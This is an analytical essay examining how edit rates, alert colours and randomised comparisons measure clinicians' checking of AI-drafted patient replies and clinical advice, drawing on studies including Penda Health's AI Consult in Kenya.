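
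### One word against a paragraph

An invented patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take her methotrexate. Patients with this disease take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The model drafts this reply:

Suppose a model drafts this reply to a patient with arthritis: "Thank you for reaching out. It is completely understandable to feel worried about sore joints, and we are here to support you. Please take your 10 mg of methotrexate once a day." The dosing instruction is dangerous, because methotrexate for arthritis is normally taken once a week and daily use can be fatal. A clinician who deletes the first two sentences but keeps the third has changed most of the text and missed the harmful error, so the amount of editing does not show whether the clinician caught the harm.

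The table shows four ways in which a clinician might deal with the draft.

| What the clinician does | Draft used | Sent unedited | Words changed, of 32 | What the patient reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it as it is | Yes | Yes | 0 | Once a day |
| Changes "day" to "week" | Yes | No | 1 | Once a week |
| Replaces the first two sentences with "Sorry your knees hurt" | Yes | No | 22 | Once a day |
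| Starts a blank reply and writes "Once a week" | No | No | Not applicable | Once a week |

The clinician who rewrote the opening changed 69% of the draft but left the fatal instruction in place, while the one who corrected the dose changed only 3%. A hospital that used edit distance to measure how carefully its staff check drafts would wrongly rate the first clinician as more careful. The share of drafts used is also a poor measure, because it treats the clinician who rejected the draft and gave safe advice as a failure of adoption.

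Real corrections can be nearly as small. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery, some of them by editing drafts from GPT-4o. One question was whether the surgeon puts a needle in the eye. The draft began by denying it, and one surgeon changed the first sentence to say that needles are used in some steps. Another surgeon, who had to edit by instructing the model, told it to remove the sentence. Both surgeons removed the false statement, but only the first told the patient that needles are used.

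To measure changes in meaning, researchers have to classify the edits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that overall similarity scores don't show what content changed. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which concerns drafted summaries of hospital stays, sorts edits by the clinician's apparent intent, such as correcting an imprecise diagnosis or adding a consultation that the draft left out. It also separates edits that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one person's taste. This distinction helps in judging safety, though whoever sorts the edits has to infer the intent from the text.

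*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimates the editing a draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician wrote independently. The content score measures whether the two texts share the same facts and instructions, and the theme score measures only whether they contain the same kinds of statement, such as a question about symptoms or a plan for treatment. On 300 real patient messages, three small models with minimal prompting had an average F1 of 0.10 for content and 0.58 for theme. Their drafts covered roughly the right kinds of thing but rarely the same specifics. A theme score can't detect the methotrexate error, because "once a day" and "once a week" belong to the same theme.

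By the content score, a clinician would have to delete about 93% of an average draft and add about three quarters of their own reply to match what they would have written alone. Clinicians who receive a draft seldom change it that much.

### Replies to patients with cancer

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that physicians wrote alone with model drafts that they edited. The study took place in Boston in 2023, so the model was an early version of GPT-4. The model generated 100 scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks about a symptom, and an oncologist checked that they were realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send.

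The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians helped to sort the replies' content into ten categories. On this measure, the edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts but differed clearly from the replies the physicians had written alone. Compared with the physicians' own replies, the drafts contained more education and advice on self-care, and less often included instructions to come in, whether urgently or not.

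The physicians' replies also became more alike in content, with an average kappa of 0.10 when they wrote alone and 0.52 when they edited drafts. This consistency is welcome if the draft is right, but it is not evidence of better care, because six physicians who keep the same sentence will agree with one another whether or not it is safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment of the patient as well as its phrasing. Their comparison supports this better than a record of edits could, because it includes what the same physicians wrote without a draft. However, the physicians may have already agreed with the drafts' longer advice and lacked the time to type it themselves.

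The physicians judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one more. Most of these drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Because 56 of the 100 drafts received two ratings, the 11 ratings could represent as few as six drafts, although the figures are often repeated as a share of drafts. The physicians were also rating the drafts before editing, so the figures don't measure how many dangerous replies would have reached a patient.

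To find that out, researchers need to know in advance which drafts are wrong. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts for primary care physicians. Researchers can then calculate the share of errors that were corrected, and they know that an unedited draft containing an error is a failure to catch it. As in the experiments with planted diagnoses, the result depends on how conspicuous the errors are.

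### When the draft goes out unchanged

A draft sent without changes has an edit distance of zero whether the clinician read it carefully and agreed with it, skimmed it, or didn't read it at all. The same ambiguity affects the 62% of Kenyan consultations without a change attributable to the model, and the red alerts that clinicians left unresolved in the later version of AI Consult.

Interviews suggest a fourth possibility, that clinicians sometimes read a draft, disagree with it and still leave it unedited. The Indian surgeons left 110 of 144 drafts (76%) unedited when they could type changes directly. One explained that a draft had told patients they could wash their hair a week after surgery. This surgeon advises two weeks, but left the draft alone because it was "not completely wrong". Sharma and colleagues regard this as a sign of automation bias. It may also be reasonable tolerance,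 like accepting a colleague's habits. Which description fits better depends on how much the extra week matters.

The timings make it less likely that the surgeons were sending drafts unread. They spent an average of 27.9 seconds on each answer in this part of the study and 50.2 seconds on each one they edited, which implies an average of about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. These drafts were about 60 words long, so 21 seconds was enough to read the question and the answer once, but not to look anything up. Because this is an average, a surgeon could still have approved some drafts in three seconds.

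Leaving the drafts mostly alone doesn't seem to have made the answers worse. Other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how the answers had been produced, rated edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. Edited drafts received seven harmful ratings, compared with 14 for answers written from scratch. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, so part of the difference may come from what busy surgeons left out.

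Clinicians in working hospitals seem far less willing to send a draft unedited. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for edits in live pilots. Differences in setting probably explain much of this. The Indian questions were general ones with standard answers, and the surgeons could not discard the draft and start from scratch. An American doctor answering a real patient has to fit the reply to that patient's record and can ignore the draft.

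Better models will probably raise the share of drafts sent unedited. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated three sets of draft replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of expected editing effort, Epic's drafts averaged 2.38, while drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 1.46 with GPT-4.1 and 1.41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not measure editing time, so these scores reflect only the clinicians' impressions. If most drafts need no change, an unedited draft becomes even weaker evidence that anybody checked it.

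### When the edit is only about tone

A high edit distance can also mislead. When Sharma and colleagues classified the surgeons' edits, they counted 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions of missing or local information, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, and nine changes of wording or structure. Corrections made up fewer than one edit in five. More often, the surgeons wanted a shorter answer, and one said that the model used several lines where a surgeon would give a single "no".

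Deleting text is easier than noticing what is missing from it. When the surgeons typed their edits directly, they made 39 deletions and 27 substitutions but only 14 additions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise something that isn't there. This is a concern for the drafts in the Boston study, which often didn't tell patients to come in. A physician who shortens such a draft will produce a substantial edit distance but may still send the reply without that instruction.

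Editing habits also vary widely between clinicians. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in drafted visit notes and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), four of 207 clinicians accepted their drafts almost unchanged, while 28 rewrote them heavily. Specialty explains some of the variation, but differences in draft quality are unlikely to account for a more than 30-fold range between physicians. An edit rate therefore depends on the clinician as well as the draft. Comparing clinicians with their own usual level of editing is more informative, because a sudden fall could be a reason to check whether they have stopped reading the drafts.

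### Recommendations before a virtual visit

At a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, a chat program asks each patient about 25 questions. Before the physician meets the patient by video, the software combines the answers with the patient's record and suggests diagnoses, drugs, tests and referrals. The physician enters the final decisions separately, so there is no text to edit, but researchers can compare the recommendations with the decisions in much the same way.

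Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, made this comparison for 461 visits in the summer of 2024. The software combines statistical models trained on earlier visits with rules based on guidelines, and is not an LLM. It withholds most of its advice when it has low confidence about whether the patient needs an emergency department. The study excluded the 133 visits where this happened, so its results apply to cases in which the software had relatively high confidence.

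The recommendations matched the physician's decisions in 262 visits (56.8%). A visit counted as a match only if the two agreed on the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the type of laboratory test, and both urgent and non-urgent referrals, so a disagreement about one test made the whole visit a mismatch.

Four experienced physicians then rated all the mismatched visits and a sample of the matched ones. After weighting the ratings to represent all 461 visits, Zeltzer and colleagues report that the software's advice was optimal in 77.1% and potentially harmful in 2.8%, compared with 67.1% and 4.6% for the treating physicians. The raters knew which recommendations came from the software, and they were employees of K Health, which makes the software and paid for the study. The kappa of 0.756 between raters is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on their final scores. In 114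 of the 199 mismatched visits, the first two raters had disagreed so much that a third joined them to discuss the case before the scores were final.

The study can't show whether physicians relied on the software's advice, because they had to scroll down to see it and nobody recorded whether they did. The advice was potentially harmful in the equivalent of about 13 visits, and in about eight of these the physician's decision was potentially harmful too. This overlap doesn't show that physicians followed the advice. The patient may have given both the same misleading history, the physician may have made the same mistake without seeing the advice, or the physician's decision may have differed from the software's advice. In another 13% of visits, the software's advice was optimal and the physician's decision was inadequate or potentially harmful. The physicians may have rejected the advice or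 never seen it.

A mismatch may also mean that the physician had learned something new. Some patients told the physician things that contradicted their answers in the chat, such as whether they were short of breath. In other visits, the physician could see on video that the software's diagnosis was wrong. The raters preferred the physician's decision in 40 of the 111 mismatches they examined most closely, most often because the software had recommended an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. They preferred the software's advice in the other 71, frequently because the physician had not ordered a suitable test. Departing from the advice was therefore often a mistake, but a clinic that tried to eliminate departures would also lose the 40 that the raters preferred.

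### What viewing time and keystrokes add

The main question about the Cedars-Sinai physicians is whether they saw the recommendations, and a log of what was on the screen would have helped answer it. If the recommendations never appeared on a physician's screen, they can't have influenced the decision. A recommendation that did appear may still have gone unread, since a draft can stay open while the clinician answers the telephone. Viewing time also measures how long checking takes. In one trial in the review by Hu and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes research at New York University in which replies took about 20 seconds less with a draft, although reviewing and editing drafts might cancel out the saving.

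Keystroke logs show how a clinician arrived at the final text. A clinician who changes "once a day" to "once a week" and then changes it back has considered the model's dose and accepted it, but the final text is the same as if they had never noticed the dose. Keystroke and similar logs also record effort that edit distance misses. When the Indian surgeons could change drafts only by instructing the model, each edited answer took them 85 seconds, compared with 50 seconds when they typed the changes themselves, yet the edit distances did not differ significantly. Some surgeons had to give several instructions to get one answer right, and two answers took seven each.

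Later corrections can show that a draft should not have been sent. If a nurse writes to an arthritis patient the next morning to say that the dose is weekly, whoever sent the first reply evidently approved the draft without thinking it through. Researchers could search for second messages, cancelled prescriptions and calls from pharmacists in the days after each reply, though they would find only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

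These records don't show why a clinician kept or changed something. One way to find out is to ask clinicians to think aloud as they work, as Rahdari and colleagues did in the study where clinicians scanned an LLM's answers for a single confirming cue. The same clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the LLM as a specialist and had them write it a formal clinical note, which suggests that the chat format is partly responsible for shallow reading. But thinking aloud probably makes people more careful than usual.

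### Why Penda's clinicians ignored advice

Obong'o and colleagues asked staff at eight Penda clinics about version 1 of AI Consult and mapped how they used it during a visit. Clinicians decided whether to request advice, which prompt to choose, whether to follow the reply, whether to ask again when test results arrived, and whether to use the suggested plan or write their own. Any of these decisions could lead to a final note that doesn't match the advice.

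Staff often didn't consult the tool because the case looked familiar. Unreliable internet also discouraged use, since a late reply is little use to a patient who is ready to leave. Nine staff thought the tool lengthened consultations, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to consult a colleague. Some had also been sceptical at first or afraid that the tool would replace them. Training and support from colleagues seem to have helped, and use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months.

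Clinicians who read the advice and still rejected it often had good reasons. The model sometimes suggested drugs they could not get or tests that a clinic at Penda's level doesn't usually perform. Its advice on fluids for dehydration and on diabetes drugs could differ from the national protocol. Four staff said it misidentified medicines, and one gave the example of Zefcolin, a local cough syrup that it had taken for an antibiotic. If the model warns against the syrup as an unnecessary antibiotic and the clinician keeps it, a reviewer who checks only whether the plan changed will record that the clinician ignored advice.

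The reasons for accepting advice were more general. Fourteen staff said the advice was accurate most of the time, and 13 said it reminded them of steps they had overlooked or drew their attention to abnormal vital signs. These answers explain why clinicians trusted the tool overall, but not why a clinician followed a particular harmful suggestion.

The interviewers came from PATH, a health organisation separate from Penda, which should have made it easier for clinicians to speak frankly. Participants were chosen at random within each clinic, so the sample should not have favoured enthusiasts. But Penda staff co-wrote the study, and people rarely tell an interviewer that they approved something without reading it. They also can't report advice they failed to notice. The number of people who mention a reason doesn't show how often it applies, because a clinician who remembers one absurd suggestion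 about a cough syrup may have rejected dozens of sound ones for lack of time. Interviewers could get more accurate answers by going through three of the day's records with a clinician at the end of a shift and asking about each piece of advice that didn't affect the plan.

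## Comparing clinicians with and without the tool in working clinics

To find out what Penda's clinicians would have done without AI Consult, researchers need to compare them with similar clinicians who don't have it. Penda created a comparison group when it introduced version 2 of the tool. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics had the tool, and Korom and colleagues compared their visits with those of the other half.

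Penda randomised clinicians within each clinic because its clinics serve different populations. The groups were still not fully balanced, since clinics along the Thika Road accounted for 43% of visits with the tool and 34% of visits without it. Group sizes also differed, with 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not, partly because some had left Penda before the rollout began.

Penda recorded 87,931 visits in this period. The researchers excluded about 40% of them, mostly visits in which clinicians write little in the record, such as over-the-counter purchases and laboratory tests that patients request themselves. They also excluded visits without the patient's consent and visits that involved clinicians from both groups. This left 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it.

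Those two numbers add up to 39,579, but the study reports a total of 39,849, as does a 2026 abstract by Korom and colleagues. The first number probably has two digits swapped, because OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives it as 20,859. The mistake doesn't affect the error rates, which come from a much smaller sample.

### Fewer errors in the notes

The 108 physicians scored a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study was about a tool or which visits had involved it. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 again counts as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after an induction month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

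| What the physicians scored | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Absolute difference | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Adjusted relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 8.8 points | 32% (22 to 41) | 25% (10 to 38) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 3.6 points | 10% (1 to 19) | 10% (−1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 5.5 points | 16% (7 to 24) | 17% (7 to 26) |
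| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 7.2 points | 13% (7 to 18) | 12% (5 to 19) |

The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat. The number needed to treat is the number of visits it takes to avoid one error. It was about 14 for treatment errors and 18 for diagnostic errors.

The last column adjusts for differences between clinics and patients, and for similarities among visits to the same clinician. After this adjustment, the reduction for investigations could be due to chance. The results for diagnosis and treatment barely change.

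The treatment error rate of 57% is based on a broad definition of error. An antibiotic with no documented reason scores 1, and one that is broader than necessary scores 2. For diagnosis, a vague label such as "bacterial infection unspecified" scores 2 if the notes support something more precise. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A high baseline enlarges the absolute reductions but not, by itself, the relative ones. The definition of an error seems the more serious concern, because readers may picture missed meningitis when the physicians were mostly marking down unnecessary drugs.

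The physicians also ticked specific faults from a list of 25, and these give a better idea of what changed.

| Fault | Without the tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Key details missing from the history | 69.1% | 58.9% |
| Examination of the relevant part of the body not documented | 45.2% | 34.3% |
| No advice to the patient or follow-up plan | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Inappropriate medication | 59.4% | 52.3% |
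| Main diagnosis probably wrong | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Relevant additional diagnosis missing | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Needed referral missing | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| Needed escalation of care missing | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Wrong dose of an appropriate drug | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Unjustified tests | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Only the first five of the ten differences are statistically significant. The largest changes are in what clinicians wrote down. Wrong doses and missing escalations, which are among the faults most likely to injure someone, hardly changed, but they were uncommon enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The result for additional diagnoses is surprising because Penda instructed the model to return red if the clinician omitted an obvious one, such as anaemia.

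### Alerts that nobody saw

The model also ran during the comparison group's visits, in what Penda calls *shadow mode*. The software logged the model's responses to the notes, but the clinicians saw no colours or advice. Researchers therefore know which alerts these clinicians would have received and how often they fixed the problem anyway. The review of version 1 lacked this information.

Korom and colleagues used the logs to calculate two rates. A visit *started red* if the model's first response was red in at least one category, such as history or treatment. It was *left in red* if the last response was red in at least one category. Suppose the clinical officer in the invented case orders only a urine test, and the model returns red because there is no pregnancy test. If the officer adds one, and the model runs again and returns green, the visit started red but was not left in red.

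| Share of visits | With the tool, at the start | With the tool, at the end | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, then 40% |

The similar rates at the start suggest that randomisation produced comparable groups, at least by the model's standard. They also show that displaying alerts achieved little at first. By the end, clinicians with the tool left half as many visits in red as those without it.

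Clinicians' responses to alerts explain only part of that gap of 20 percentage points. In the comparison group, 45–50% of visits started red and about 40% ended red, so clinicians cleared alerts they had never seen in roughly 5–10% of visits, perhaps because a test result arrived or they finished typing. With the tool, 35% started red and 20% ended red, so clinicians cleared alerts in about 15%. This extra clearing explains about 5–10 points of the gap. The other 10–15 points arose because fewer visits started red with the tool. This split is rough, because a visit can also start without a red alert and end with one.

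Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes. They considered whether an alert about the history might have led to a better diagnosis later in the same visit, but the rate of first red alerts also fell when they looked at the history alone. Clinicians probably learned some medicine, but they may also have learned how the software behaves. The software checks a note when the clinician moves to another field, so clinicians tired of pop-ups can avoid many by finishing the note before clicking elsewhere. Penda could test this by hiding the alerts from experienced users for a month and asking physicians to rate those users' decisions.

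Clinicians also varied widely around these averages. The left-in-red rate at the 10th percentile of clinicians fell from 20% to zero, while the rate at the 90th percentile rose towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the clinicians with the highest rates were generally disengaged.

### What a green result is worth

A low left-in-red rate is good for patients only if the colours reflect the quality of care. To check whether they do, the researchers compared the model's final colour with the physicians' scores, including for visits where the model ran without showing its output.

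| Physicians found an error in | Final response red | Final response yellow | Final response green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Physicians found errors in about two thirds of the treatments that ended red and a third of those that ended green. Some of the mismatch between the colours and the physicians' scores comes from the physicians, who often disagreed with one another. For investigations, the colour did not indicate whether there was an error, which may help explain why the tool's effect on investigations was small and uncertain.

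The colour is therefore a useful warning but a poor target, and from March Penda used it as a target by telling each clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate and how they ranked among their peers. A clinician can lower that rate by treating the patient better, but also by writing whatever clears the alert or by abandoning a sound decision that the model flags. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Switching to tablets, which the patient would have vomited, might have cleared the alert.

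The left-in-red rate also gives clinicians no reason to open yellow alerts, although more than half of the treatments that ended yellow contained an error. This could matter for the invented woman with the missed period. Penda's instructions to the model give yellow as the correct response for a 30-year-old woman with three days of lower abdominal pain and no menstrual history in her notes. An officer with similar notes would see only a bell, and could leave the alert unopened and keep a perfect score at that stage of the visit. Penda set a lenient threshold for gaps in the history to avoid too many red alerts, but a missing menstrual history can lead a clinician to treat an ectopic pregnancy as a urinary infection.

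Clinicians may come under more pressure to avoid the model's alerts. *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics* (Park, 2025) quotes Sarah Kiptinness, Penda's head of medical services, on plans to use the alerts to give each clinician feedback on their strengths and weaknesses. That feedback could be valuable teaching if supervisors also read some of the notes behind the alert counts.

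The table also doesn't prove that clearing a red alert makes treatment safer, because visits that end green may have been simple from the start. Korom and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing only visits that had at least one red response in the relevant category. Among these, diagnostic errors were 31.5% lower with the tool and treatment errors 18.0% lower. Both reductions were larger than those across all visits, as one would expect if the alerts helped. But this comparison is no longer fully random, because clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some red alerts, and the visits in which they still received one may have differed from the comparison group's.

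### The tool and the coaching

Penda worked to increase use of the tool, an effort it called "active deployment". Well-regarded colleagues in each clinic explained how they used the tool, managers offered individual coaching, and training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The comparison group received neither the alerts nor this attention.

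The induction month gives some idea of the tool's effect before most of that work began.

| Relative reduction in errors (95% interval) | Induction, to 28 February | Main period, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| History | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Investigations | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

When clinicians had received initial training but active deployment had not begun, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues treat the larger effects from March as evidence that active deployment worked, and it probably contributed. But Penda was also repairing the tool in February. Alerts sometimes failed to appear or arrived late until engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Early versions also flagged missing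 blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. By March, clinicians had a better tool and a month's practice with it, so active deployment can't account for all of the improvement.

The increase is also less certain than it appears in the table. Judging from the published intervals, a change as large as the one from 4% to 13% in the estimated effect on treatment would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the true effect had stayed the same. For diagnosis, the probability is about 18%. The estimate for investigations fell.

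The results from March therefore measure the combined effect of alerts, coaching and ranking. Coaching and ranking might improve prescribing without any model. OpenAI describes the reductions as comparable to those from antibiotic stewardship programmes, which try to reduce unnecessary prescriptions. If such programmes can achieve similar reductions without an LLM, it is hard to know how much the alerts added to the effect of the coaching.

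Penda could have used shadow mode to measure what the alerts contributed apart from the coaching. It already had left-in-red rates for the comparison group, so it could have coached half of those clinicians and told them how they ranked while still hiding the alerts, then compared them with coached clinicians who saw the alerts. The distinction may not matter to a manager who intends to provide both, but a clinic that buys the software and skips the coaching has no good reason to expect the results from March.

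The study may underestimate the tool's effect, because the two groups worked side by side and clinicians without the tool may have copied good habits from those who had it. One clinician with the tool noticed that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without it, and the comparison group's median note length rose from about 400 characters to 490 during the study.

### Better notes or better care

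The physicians scored what the clinicians had written without seeing any patients, and one of the tool's main functions is to make clinicians write more. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

This affects the history score most. Following the rating form, physicians graded how thoroughly the clinician had documented the history and examination, not whether the reasoning was correct. The 32% reduction in history errors therefore means fuller notes. Clinicians may have asked more questions and examined patients more carefully, or they may have written down more of what they already asked and found. Notes were already longer with the tool at the start of the study (about 500 characters against 400), which could be an immediate effect of the alerts or a difference in habits between the two groups.

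The treatment score also depends on the notes. Suppose an officer sees pus on a child's tonsils, doesn't write it down and prescribes amoxicillin. A physician who reads the note finds no reason for an antibiotic and scores the treatment 1. With the tool, an alert flags the prescription, the officer adds the pus to the note, and the score rises to 4 or 5. The child gets the same medicine either way, so the treatment has not improved, though the better note may help the next clinician. The score would also rise if the officer had never looked at the throat and added the finding only to clear the alert, but the record would then be false.

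Longer notes can also lower a score, since they give the physician more facts that the treatment might contradict. Overall, though, the bias probably favours the tool, because the model's alerts flag the same mismatches between notes and plan that the physicians were looking for. The model graders found larger effects than the physicians did, and may have been even more susceptible to this bias.

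Some of the improvement must be real. In one published example, a clinician was about to give the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea and no sign of a parasite. The model returned a red alert, and the clinician removed the drug before the child took it. It is unclear how much of the 13% reduction consists of cases like this one.

Researchers could check this with measures that don't depend on the notes. The simplest would be to count the antibiotics each group prescribed for coughs and colds. They could also send trained actors with known symptoms to both groups, or have a second clinician examine a sample of patients. The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, which compared reviewing notes with examining patients, suggests that examining patients could show a much smaller improvement.

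The extra documentation also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. If visits ran back to back, an officer would see about 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6. UCSF CODEX says errors fell without disruption to the workflow, which is hard to reconcile with visits that last a quarter longer. The gap was largest in visits where the model ran many times, so clinicians probably spent the extra time on its responses. For a patient, a longer visit could mean a more careful examination or more waiting while the officer types.

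### What happened to the patients

Among patients who answered Penda's routine call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they felt the same or worse, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Similar shares of the two groups had gone to another clinic or hospital on their own initiative (3.0% and 2.9%) or made an unplanned return visit to Penda (6.0% and 6.2%).

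Just over 60% of patients in each group did not answer, or Penda did not reach them. The equal response rates are somewhat reassuring, but different kinds of patient could still be missing from each group. If outcomes among the missing patients were only 0.3 percentage points worse with the tool than without it, they would cancel the half-point advantage among those who answered. Korom and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory and say that the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

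Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of prescribing quality. When the physicians judged that a patient had received an inappropriate drug, the patient was less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than when they judged all the drugs appropriate (12.3%). Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may buy it elsewhere. A tool that stopped unnecessary prescriptions could therefore increase the share of patients who seek outside care, making the results on this measure look worse.

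Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports in this period, seven in the group with the tool and five in the other. Penda's team concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of them. There are too few reports to draw any conclusion from the difference between seven and five, so the details of the reports are more useful than the counts.

In three of the five reports from the comparison group, the model had returned red alerts that might have prevented the problem, but the clinician couldn't see them. One of these reports concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, who died. In three of the seven reports from the group with the tool, the model had given a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm. One of these concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who also died. The model had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check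 of the child's breathing, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The visit took place early in the induction period, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

In three other reports from the group with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer course. The clinicians had misdiagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, overlooked a positive test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, and prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues count these as failures to prevent harm, because the tool did not change what happened in the visit. This is fair if the clinician would have done the same without the tool. But if a green tick discouraged the clinician from checking, the missing warning contributed to the harm. A safety report can't show whether that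 happened.

The study therefore found better notes, probably some better decisions, and no clear difference in patient outcomes. The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues had similar results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that six Kenyan family physicians judged diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool, but that treatment failures did not fall significantly.

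### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI makes the model and paid for the study. It also advised on the tool's further development, selected the 108 physicians, and took part in the analysis and writing. Of the 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, seven worked for OpenAI, and one, from Nairobi County, worked for neither.

Random assignment and blind scoring limit how much this could have influenced the scores. The researchers published their analysis code but withheld the data for privacy reasons, so outsiders can check the method but can't recalculate the results.

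Blind scoring doesn't prevent bias in how researchers present their results, and some of the results here are presented generously. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool answered the survey, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to reply, but the abstract reports that all clinicians with the tool said it had improved the quality of their care.

The abstract also estimates that the tool would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda, based on applying the 7.2-point reduction to 400,000 annual visits. But that total is close to the yearly rate of all Penda visits during the study, including over-the-counter purchases and other visits that the researchers excluded. If only about 60% of visits are of the kind they studied, the same reduction would prevent errors in roughly 17,000 visits a year.

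## A randomised trial that followed patients for 14 days

Penda's rollout of version 2 ended on 18 April 2025. Four days later, Agweyu and colleagues began a randomised trial of the same tool in 16 Penda clinics. The main outcome was patients' health over 14 days of follow-up. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

The trial's statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. This made it a cluster-randomised trial, in which each officer's patients were assigned as a group. Randomising individual patients would have meant switching the alerts on and off for the same officer, who might remember an alert from one patient when treating the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July. It excluded emergencies, routine visits such as vaccinations, and anyone who could not be telephoned afterwards.

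Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those who didn't answer. They lost contact with only 90 patients, less than 1%, whereas Penda's routine calls during the rollout had reached fewer than two in five. Neither the callers nor the patients knew which officers had the tool.

The short gap between the rollout and the trial is a weakness. Some officers in the control group had probably used version 2 until the week before the trial, and clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts during the rollout. Such learning would make the two groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

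### What counted as a treatment failure

A patient counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, they returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, had an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral, an inappropriate prescription or death. Researchers combine events into a *composite* outcome like this because each event alone may be too rare to study. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes easiest to attribute to a model tend to matter less to patients than outcomes like death, which have many other causes.

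A composite outcome gives every event the same weight. A child who comes back with the same cough counts as one failure, and so would the hypothetical woman with the missed period if she died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. Only 31 of the 196 failures involved death or hospital admission, so the result mostly reflects milder events.

The parts of a composite outcome can also move in opposite directions. In the rollout, clinicians with the tool more often gave advice or planned a follow-up. If clinicians tell more patients to return when they don't improve, more will return, and those visits will count as extra failures in the composite even though the patients are safer.

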